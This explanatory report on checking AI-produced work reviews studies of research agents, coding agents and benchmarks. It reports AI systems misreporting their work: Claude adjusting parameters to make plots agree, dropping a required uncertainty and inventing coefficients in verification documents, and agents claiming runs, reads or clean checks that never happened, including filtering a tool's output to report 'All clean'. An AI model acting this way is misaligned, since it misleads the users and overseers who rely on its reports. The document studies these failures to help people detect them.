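Newer agents still write papers that don't match their records. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading agents on 15 research problems each, and 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check by an AI judge. The failure rate depends on the judge. In a sample of 30 papers, the original judge passed six and a second judge passed 12.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 211 reported results from these papers by hand and found 53 without proper support. Six of the 53 were missing from the agent's files, and the other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, model or measure. One paper reported a value of 0.9992 for its new method, but that value came from the baseline run. Another reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds.

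A checker who searches the output files for a reported number will therefore find it almost every time, whether or not the reported result is correct. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, this search found a match for 87% to 95% of the unsupported results. When they deliberately altered numbers, for example by changing 0.4583 to 0.4590, about 88% still matched something in the files, because an agent's files hold so many numbers. The checker has to read the label next to the value and confirm that it names the same model, dataset and measure as the paper.

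Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares these labels automatically. People confirmed 78 of the 85 results it certified. But it certified only about a third of the traceable results, and most of the results it left uncertified had a proper source. A failed search is therefore a reason to look further, as with FabScore's unverifiable claims.

Someone who finds a figure under the correct label may stop checking too early, because the label doesn't show how the script produced the figure. The 85.5% success rate would pass a check of its label if the script had saved it under the right name. A full trace goes from the paper to the results file and then to the code that wrote the file.

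### Contracts worth $34 million

In June 2025, ProPublica reported on a script that helped the US government choose which Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) contracts to cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, wrote the script for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). He used AI to help write the code and finished a first version on 18 March, the day after he started.

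The script sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without it. According to ProPublica's companion article on the prompts, the model saw only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, each time. The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

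It also listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes the script had given the model an outdated version of the contract, and other times the model had picked up an unrelated number from the page.

Counting how often each value occurs, which a spreadsheet can do in seconds, would have exposed the problem, because 1,100 contracts had exactly the same price. A repeated value doesn't prove an error, since some contracts may share a standard price or limit. But it shows which entries to check, and looking up a handful of the $34 million contracts would very likely have settled the question.

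Random checks might have taken much longer. ProPublica doesn't say how many contracts the script processed. If it processed all 76,000 that the VA was reviewing, the 1,100 suspicious ones were 1.4% of the total. A random sample of 20 contracts would then have had only a 25% chance of including a suspicious one, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of 206. If all 1,100 were among the 2,000 or so that the script flagged, a random sample of three from that list would have had about a 91% chance of including one.

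A checker can also miss an error by opening the wrong document. Someone who compared the value with the same outdated contract might have found the same figure and recorded a match. The correct values were in public databases such as USASpending, and experts told ProPublica that the script should have taken them from there instead of asking a model to read them.

No check of the values would have revealed that the model read only the opening pages, because that limit appears only in the code. But a filter for rows with missing fields would have found one suspect contract. The model had marked every field "not found" and still called the contract "munchable", assuming it was for administrative services. It was actually for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients.

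Lavingia acknowledged to ProPublica that the code had flaws, saying, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He blamed a lack of time and proper tools, and said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it. He said that VA staff later corrected the wrong values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA also described several rounds of review by its experts.

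ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, but did not show that a wrong value led to any of these decisions. It is also unclear how thorough the reviews were. VA employees said that earlier that year, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their response to 255 characters.

The reporters could examine all this because a source gave them the code, some of its results and the contracts it had flagged. Two of them explain in GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) that they then looked up contracts on public websites and spoke to people who knew what the work involved. Like Herndon with the Reinhart and Rogoff spreadsheet, they needed the working files, because a list of contracts to cancel would not have shown how the script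 had read them.

### A physicist's uncertainty band

A figure in a theoretical calculation comes from a derivation, so checking it takes much more than looking up a value. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through such a calculation in December 2025. The problem concerned the C-parameter, a single number that describes the shape of the debris from colliding electrons and positrons. The usual approximations break down at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, and the aim was to correct the prediction there.

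Schwartz allowed himself only text prompts and left all the calculating, coding and writing to Claude. After three days he had a 20-page draft with plausible equations and plots that matched his expectations. Then he read it closely and found that much of it had no support.

| What was wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the error | Schwartz questioned a term that seemed off |
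| A plot's uncertainty band left out part of the uncertainty, and Claude had smoothed the curve | The plot looked too good |
| The paper's central formula came from a different physical system | Schwartz spent hours confirming where the problem lay |
| Documents headed as verification contained coefficients that weren't in the paper | Schwartz challenged them, and Claude admitted it had invented terms |
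| The draft stated how one kind of radiation changes the C-parameter without deriving it, and got it wrong | Schwartz told Claude to start again from scratch |

Before Schwartz discovered the false uncertainty band, he had asked Claude to double-check the work until it reported no more errors. He had also told it exactly which three kinds of uncertainty to include, but Claude dropped one on the grounds that it made the band too wide. The correct plot in the published paper looks much like the false one, so looking at the plot could not have shown which was right. A reader would have had to trace the band to the code and count the uncertainties in it.

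The wrong central formula was the more serious error, because all the later results depended on it. Recomputing a value from the formula would have confirmed the wrong answer, as it would have for the analyst who counted returned items. Schwartz admits he didn't spot the error right away either, because the formula looked natural.

He made the most progress with standard checks in his field, such as whether the result reduces to a known one in a simple case. He had to tell Claude which checks to run, but it then did each in about five minutes, and every one exposed bugs. Such a check is useful only if incorrect code could fail it. At one point Claude had simplified a formula to the product of two factors, so setting one factor to 1 always gave the other. The program would have passed a test of that case whether or not the physics was right.

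Getting the results right took about a week. Schwartz also had two other AI models check the work, but he found terms that they and Claude had all missed. He considers the finished paper a real contribution and estimates that Claude made him ten times as fast.

This is one expert's account of one project, and the model is no longer Anthropic's newest. Anthropic published it on its website as a guest post by Schwartz in March 2026. Schwartz is enthusiastic about the method, which makes the long list of faults he reports more convincing. Someone without his training would probably have accepted the draft.

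### When an agent reports that it has checked

Schwartz complains that Claude says it has verified something when it hasn't. A user can check a claim like "all tests pass" or "I verified the totals" against the record of what the agent did, just as they would trace a number to its source.

Sometimes a model reports the result of a calculation that was never run. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a search of stored model answers for statements that a computer had run a calculation and returned a result. The search flagged 26 answers, and two experts confirmed that ten of them presented as fact a run that had never taken place. The search looked only for certain wordings, so it can't show how common this is. A user of a chatbot that runs code can easily check for it by opening the record of the run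 that supposedly produced the number.

A reported result may also come from a run made before the last edit to the code. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building other agents. Four of the six unsupported reports on agents built from scratch described code as working or verified although the code, or the part in question, had never run in its final form. A user can catch this by comparing the time of the last edit with the time of the last run, or by running the final version.

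Agents also claim to have read more than they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of test runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Comparing the required files with the files the agent opened would reveal which files went unread.

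*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures for everyday programming. The researchers drew a random sample of real sessions between developers and coding agents and compared 435 of the agents' work reports with the records. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels. Some of these claims are minor, such as one that a list had "infinite scroll" when it had a "Load more" button.

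Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. More than two-thirds overstated what the work had achieved. The agent had often run a real check, but on something other than what it claimed. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with, then reported that the plugin should start normally. It hung when the user tried it with the real program. Another agent ran a code-checking tool on 236 files and wrote "All clean", but it had filtered the tool's output down to the line with the file count, which would have appeared even if the tool had found errors.

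Users needed another 4.3 messages on average to sort out such a claim. These are only the cases that users noticed, so we can learn little from them about the false claims that nobody questioned.

An agent's admission of failure seems more reliable than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports were claims that the work was complete, while none of the 21 admissions of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. A user with little time is therefore better off checking claims of success first, by asking which command the agent ran, on which version, and what the output was.

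## Software changes: passing tests, human review and the volume of code

A user can easily confirm from the record of a run that all tests passed, but how much this shows about the program depends on what the tests cover. Many software teams therefore also have a colleague read each change before it becomes part of the program. But coding agents can write changes much faster than people can read them.

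### A test suite is a fixed sample

Each test in a suite runs some of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A suite for the shop manager's script might include an order for two items at 3,000 cents each, which should come to $60, and one with a returned item. Even thousands of tests would only sample the script's behaviour, because there are far more possible orders than anyone could list.

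A test suite checks the same sample of cases on every run, so it is good at detecting when something that used to work has stopped working. But if no test includes a misspelled store code, rerunning the suite won't show how the software handles one.

A passing test suite also puts no upper bound on the error rate. The rule of three would give one if the test inputs were random, but programmers test the cases they think of, and the author of the code has often thought of the same ones. An agent that can read the tests can keep revising the code until they pass, whether or not the code handles other inputs.

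### More tests, lower scores

In 2023, researchers often measured how well language models wrote code with HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks. Each task had an average of 9.6 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed them. Liu, Xia and colleagues raised the average to 764 in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so 20 of the 145 programs that had passed the original tests failed the larger set.

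One task is to write a function called "common" that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's version found the shared elements and sorted them correctly, but its last line converted the sorted list into a Python set, which removes duplicates but doesn't keep the order.

| First list | Second list | Correct answer | ChatGPT's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | empty | empty | empty |
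| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The first three rows are original tests, and the last is one that Liu and colleagues added. The usual version of Python stores the numbers of a small set in eight slots, according to their remainder after division by 8, and reads the slots in order. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore happen to come out sorted, but 8 has a remainder of 0 and comes out before 1. Any test whose answer contains only whole numbers from 0 to 7 would pass, so more tests of this kind would not have exposed the fault.

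Liu and colleagues created the extra tests by having ChatGPT write about 30 inputs per task and then using a program to alter them, for example by repeating an item in a list. The expected outputs came from each task's reference solution, so the tests checked for agreement with that solution and worked only if it was right. Of the 164 reference solutions, 18 had defects. One, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected the 31st of every month because of missing brackets, and none of the original tests had revealed this. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference solutions before using them.

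They also looked for a small subset of the new tests that would work nearly as well as the full set. The counts in this table are calculated from GPT-4's published scores.

| Tests | Average number per task | Faulty GPT-4 programs caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 9.6 | 0 |
| With tests added to run the same branches as the full set | 11.3 | 4 |
| With tests added to catch small faults planted in correct programs | 11.4 | 9 |
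| With tests added to catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 16 |
| With all three kinds added | 16.1 | 17 |
| Full set | 764.1 | 20 |

Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. The second row suggests that coverage is a poor guide to correctness, since running a branch once doesn't show that it works for every input. Tests based on mistakes that other models had made did much better, using less than 2% of the tests in the full set. The models are long out of date, but a team can still use the idea by adding a test for every fault it finds.

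### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

HumanEval tasks are single functions. SWE-bench Verified, a later benchmark, uses 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The others pass before and after the fix, and check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

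METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked project maintainers, who decide which changes go into a program, to judge changes that pass these tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI to solve 95 problems. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

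The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also judged 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

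The 68% is uncertain because it rests on 47 fixes. The true rate could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the score of 50% at 43% to 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. "Half" is therefore a rough figure, though a gap between test results and maintainers' decisions would remain across that range.

The figure also covers more than wrong behaviour. Maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the change didn't solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it ignored the project's conventions. METR plots these reasons for each model but doesn't give the number of rejections for each reason. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that "a meaningful chunk" were basic functional errors.

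The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to one they could accept. About 85% of the human fixes were at least 80% of the way there, but by this easier standard the models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores. This suggests that most of the rejections weren't over small matters of style, because changes with only those problems should have reached 80%.

The agents were at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a change after feedback. The review was easier for them in other ways, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests and the maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, and newer models may do better.

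Adding more tests catches more wrong changes, but not all of them. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) describes a sample of 30 changes to Django, a Python framework for websites, that had passed both the benchmark's tests and a stronger set. When the researchers rechecked them against written rules, they reclassified three as wrong. In each case, the official fix handled some input that the change did not, and neither set of tests included that input.

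### Tests that reject correct changes

A test can also fail code that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%).

In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution with a different name crashed before it could be tested.

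In another 26, the tests checked things that weren't in the description. One description covered only a missing root in a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, but the original developer had fixed three issues at once and written tests for all three. Models often fixed the issue described and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to these 138 problems, the ones models had trouble solving. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500. METR had assumed that such mistakes were rare because its maintainers found a wrongly rejected change in only one of the 27 problems they checked. But METR hadn't chosen those 27 at random, and a sample that small can't rule out a much higher rate.

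OpenAI also found that the models it tested had been trained on some of the problems or their fixes, which makes passing weaker evidence of skill. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

In that audit, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as possibly faulty. Engineers judged 249 of the flagged tasks broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole set is broken. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

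Some tests were too strict, as in the first audit. But the engineers most often named low test coverage, a problem in 9.4% of all tasks, which means that an incomplete change could pass.

A failing test is worth reading before anyone changes the code, because an agent told to make every test pass may rewrite correct code to satisfy a faulty test.

### How developers review AI-written changes

On GitHub and similar sites, a developer proposes a change as a pull request. Reviewers look at the diff, a list of the lines that the change adds and removes, and either comment or approve. Someone then merges the change into the program.

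*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The developers could name several ways to review the agents' code.

| Way of reviewing | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Comparing the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspecting diffs | 56% |
| Working out the approach behind the changes | 53% |
| Relying on automated tests | 38% |
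| Asking another developer | 21% |
| Using another AI tool | 12% |

Comparing the output with the requirements is the best of these methods for finding missing features, because a diff contains only what the agent wrote. Automated tests were far more common here than in the accounts O'Brien and colleagues collected from researchers, fewer than 3% of which mentioned a test suite. But the two surveys asked different questions, and people are more likely to tick a box than to write an answer.

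Sixty-nine percent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agent-generated code, but 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of it. Both answers could be accurate if many respondents let unread code pile up or slow down their agents to match their reading speed, but some may have overstated how carefully they review. The sample isn't representative. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey service, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones.

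A diff also doesn't show everything an agent did. An agent may delete data or read a password file while making a good change. Of the developers who reviewed most code carefully, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look, and only 20% of all respondents kept a log of such actions. To check these actions, a user has to sample from the record of commands instead of the code.

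Developers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. When some doubt remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. For an AI-written change, 55.2% would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. They also relied less on test coverage when the change was AI-written.

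Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label made no clear difference, but developers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex, which makes errors harder to see.

*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) offers a partial explanation. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. Someone who reviews an agent's change after it has passed the tests doesn't have to understand it, and can approve it while mistakenly believing they do. Spinellis bases this on general psychological research, not on a study of code review.

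### More code for the same reviewers

Public records show how many changes get any human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed open-source projects at 224 organisations that develop AI. It counted a change as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it.

About 80% of changes without detectable AI use had such a review, about the same as in early 2024. The rate for changes with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. For accounts that submitted hundreds of changes a quarter, usually with automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In projects that were active throughout, the rate for these accounts fell less, to around 40%.

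The number of comments per line fell much further. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers write only slightly more comments in total than before and spread them over far more code, though this is a rough calculation from figures for somewhat different groups.

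Cleaner code and long, repetitive files need fewer comments per line, so a lower rate doesn't prove that reviewers are less attentive. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes by four of five agents drew more comments than changes by humans, although people merged the agents' changes faster. That study counted comments per change, not per line, so the agents' changes could still have drawn fewer comments per line.

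In open source more broadly, review by a second person seems to be uncommon. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the merged changes that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the author. Many small projects have no second developer, which probably explains part of the difference from the AI organisations.

The most detailed record comes from a software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged changes per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026.

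By the tenth month, AI was writing about 90% of the changes and output per developer had nearly doubled. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes as before. Within months of the June 2025 announcement, automated review was already covering more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) stayed flat, as did the rate of later fixes. The share merged can't have moved much either, since counting only merged changes barely altered the estimates.

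### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

The revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because a change that takes down a website gets noticed and undone within hours. The new changes were also larger and included more new features, so one might expect them to cause more trouble. However, the revert rate doesn't establish that the extra code was as good as the old.

Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it instead of patching it. A silent error may go unnoticed. The revert rate therefore depends both on how many changes are faulty and on how many of the faults people notice. If reviewers and users have less time to look at each change, they can notice fewer faults even as the number of faulty changes rises.

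The following figures are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | 60 (6%) | 200 (10%) |
| Faulty changes that someone notices and reverts | 30 (half) | 60 (30%) |
| Revert rate | 3% | 3% |
| Faulty changes that remain | 30 | 140 |

The revert rate is the same in both columns, but more than four times as many faulty changes stay in the program. Even if quality hadn't changed, doubling the output would double the number of faults left behind. He and colleagues' data don't show that this happened at the company. To find out, reviewers would have to examine a random sample of merged changes from before and after, equally closely and without knowing the dates.

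### Choosing which changes to review

If people can't read every change carefully, it makes sense to choose which ones to read by how much damage a mistake could do. An hour spent reviewing code that charges customers' cards is usually more useful than an hour spent on the wording of a help page. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents already require extra human review for high-risk changes.

*On Autopilot?* found that AI-assisted changes from developers who had contributed little of a project's code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. A newcomer who relies on an AI system is probably less able to spot its mistakes, so these changes should get more scrutiny.

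But even a perfect review of the payment code is no evidence about the rest of the code, just as an auditor's check of suspicious items is no evidence about the other items. The team also has to be right about where the risks are. In the shop manager's script, for example, the merge that lost a store would have looked like routine data handling.

As in auditing, the remedy is to review all of the high-risk changes and a random sample of the others. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar scheme, not yet tried, for interviews in which developers at AI companies explain their own work to an auditor without help from AI. They calculate that a 90% chance of catching a 5% failure rate requires 45 random audits, the same number as GAO.

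Suppose a team merges 400 changes a month, of which 40 affect payments, customer data or deletion. It reviews all 40 and a random sample of 45 from the other 360. If 18 of those 360 (5%) have a serious fault, the sample has about a 91% chance of including at least one. But if reviewers recognize only 30% of the faults they see, the middle of Panko's range for programmers who inspect code alone, the chance of finding one drops to about 50%. At that recognition rate, finding no faults in the sample would be compatible with faults in as many as a fifth of the 360 changes.

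A busy team may be tempted to skip the details that mostly determine whether such a sample is defensible. The team should write the rules for what counts as high-risk in advance and base them on what the code affects, not on the agent's description of the change. It should draw the sample from all merged changes, including those that only an AI reviewer has approved. Nobody should know which low-risk changes will be sampled until those changes are finished, or people will take more care over them.

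The reviewers also need enough time, because the sample measures very little if they approve the 45 changes as quickly as everything else. A team can estimate how often its reviewers recognize faults by adding a few changes with known faults and removing them before release. When a reviewer finds a fault in a low-risk change, the team should look for the same fault elsewhere, add a test for it, and consider whether that kind of code belongs in the high-risk group.

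## Checking with a second analyst or a second AI

One reviewer can easily miss a fault, so it seems sensible to have another person or another AI check the work. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which checked published social science studies without AI, with ChatGPT's help, or almost entirely through ChatGPT.

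### Rechecking twelve published studies

The teams worked at seven events between February and November 2024, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now long outdated. Each team had seven hours to check one of 12 studies and received the article, the data and the original authors' code. The team had to reproduce a few results by running the code, look for coding errors, and propose two extra analyses to test the findings. The organisers already knew of errors in the studies, such as faulty merges and variables that didn't match the article's description, but had not made them public.

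The AI-led teams were not allowed to look at the article, data or code themselves and had to pass everything to ChatGPT and work from its replies.

| | Without AI | With ChatGPT's help | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 31 (94%) | 32 (91%) | 13 (37%) |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
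| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as teams that used ChatGPT for help. A major error is one that could affect the study's claims, such as a mistake in the main outcome variable. The differences in how many minor errors teams found could be due to chance.

The error counts depend partly on judgement, and they changed before publication. The working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), reported 1.36, 0.63 and 0.23 major errors for the three groups, and 1.42, 0.94 and 0.51 minor ones. In the journal version, the human-only teams still led on major errors but no longer led on minor ones.

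It isn't clear why teams with ChatGPT's help found fewer major errors. In the working paper, Brodeur and colleagues suggested that some of these teams relied on it too much, because teams that sent it fewer prompts found more errors. In the journal version, this pattern is reversed, and none of the differences is statistically significant. They also mention that researchers may have tried harder when they weren't sharing responsibility with an AI. Everyone who took part became a co-author, regardless of how many errors they found.

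On average, the teams missed about 85% of the known errors. Nearly all the unaided teams still reproduced the results, and the organisers had reproduced every selected result before the events. Teams could reproduce the results without finding the errors because the published numbers came from the same code, with the same errors.

### Rerunning code and rebuilding an analysis

Rerunning code repeats any errors in it, so a checker has to read the code or rebuild the analysis to find them. Rebuilding means writing new code from the data and a description of the method, then comparing the results.

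Newer agents are much better at rerunning code than the chatbots of 2024. In *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested two agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, compared with 35.8% for Codex. Codex often failed because it couldn't handle missing software packages or file paths from another computer, and it gave no answer to 17.8% of the tasks.

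Apart from ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing, the set contains only results that came out the same in three manual runs, so these figures measure the agents' skill and not the quality of the papers. The right answer to the impossible tasks was to report that something was missing. Both agents did so every time when they had only the code and data. When they also had the published article, Claude Code's success rate on these tasks fell to 63.3% (11 of 30 attempts were wrong) and Codex's to 90.0%. The agents tended to take the number from the article instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. A user who saw only the answer would have thought that the check had succeeded.

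*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could rebuild published analyses without seeing the original code. In early trials, agents that could see the published results often copied them, so the final version gave each agent the data, a description of the methods without any results, and empty copies of the tables to fill in.

The test covered 48 papers whose results people had already reproduced. For the three best agents, more than 85% of the rebuilt coefficients had the same sign as the originals, and more than 70% fell within the original's 95% confidence interval.

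Another agent compared the new code with the original to find out why results differed. Most differences arose because the paper described its methods incompletely or its code didn't match the description, and fewer came from the agents' mistakes. Someone who rebuilds an analysis can therefore expect some mismatches even when the original code is right, and will usually need to see that code to explain them. The same applies to a user who asks a colleague to rebuild an AI's analysis from a two-line request.

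Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the claim, article and data from each of 180 studies and had it analyse each study five times. It produced no usable estimate for 11 studies. For 80% of the rest, it reached the same conclusion as the original, but its average effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original for only 24%. A user who compared only the conclusions would miss many differences in effect size. Some of these differences were to be expected, because the only data available for some studies came from a later attempt to repeat them.

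Human analysts had also reanalysed 82 of these studies, most of which had their original data.

| Compared with the original study | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 standard deviations | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 standard deviations | 65% | 66% |

The model's higher agreement doesn't make it the better checker, because it had access to the article, while the human analysts were free to choose other defensible methods. Its effect sizes correlated moderately with the original ones (r = .46) but hardly at all with the human analysts' (r = .11). A checker who follows the original analysis closely is more likely to agree with it and less likely to question a doubtful choice, which is how the analyst who recounted the returned items came to confirm the AI's wrong answer.

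Evidence is mixed on how easily prompts sway a model. Alizadeh and colleagues found that subtle wording could push agents to look for an analysis that matched the reported result. Holtdirk and colleagues found little difference between a prompt encouraging support for the claim and one encouraging scepticism. As with a hand calculation, it is safest to get the new result before revealing the expected one.

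### AI reviewers and false alarms

An AI can also read finished work and list possible errors without recomputing anything. Early results were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a test on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found no more than 21.1% of the errors, and no more than 6.1% of its reports matched one. At that rate, someone would have to check about 16 reports to find one known error, though some of the other reports may have described real errors that nobody had listed.

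More recent models write much more useful reviews. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on the three standards combined, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

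The comparison probably favours the AI reviewers, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged about nine. Even so, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. They often didn't know the conventions of a specialised field, lost track of details in long documents, or exaggerated minor problems. The study also can't show what share of a paper's errors the reviewers found, because nobody had a complete list of those errors.

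People raise false alarms too. Brodeur and colleagues' teams reported an average of 0.68 false errors and about 1.9 real ones, and the three groups didn't clearly differ. A reviewer with a narrow task may raise fewer false alarms, as Claude Code did when it compared papers with their code for FabScore.

A false alarm takes less time to dismiss if the reviewer says how to test it. In one review that Kim, Yoon and colleagues reproduce, the AI noticed that a program passed a matrix to a standard function without checking that the function could handle it. The AI reported that the code stopped with an error when run on an unsuitable matrix. The program's developers could confirm this in minutes, whereas a general complaint that the method "may be unstable" could take days to settle.

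### Why agreement can be weak evidence

If two checkers often make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The chance that both are wrong is:

P(both wrong) = P(first is wrong) × P(second is wrong when first is wrong)

The chance that two analysts both get a result wrong is the first analyst's error rate multiplied by the second's error rate on the results the first got wrong. If their errors are independent, the latter is the second analyst's ordinary error rate. Suppose each analyst gets 10% of results wrong. Both are wrong in 1% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 6% if the second analyst is wrong in 60% of the cases that the first gets wrong.

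When both analysts are wrong, the error goes unnoticed only if they give the same wrong answer. The assumed rate of matching wrong answers in the table is a fifth of joint errors when the analysts are independent and two-thirds when they tend to think alike.

| Out of 1,000 results | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Only one right | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 8 | 20 |
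| Both wrong, with the same answer | 2 | 40 |
| Results on which they agree | 812 | 900 |
| Share of agreed results that are wrong | 0.2% | 4.4% |

The analysts with shared errors agree more often than those with independent errors, but their agreed results are about 18 times as likely to be wrong. A high rate of agreement may therefore come from shared errors as well as accuracy. The second analyst is still useful when errors are shared, because disagreement exposes 60 of the first analyst's 100 wrong results, compared with 98 when errors are independent.

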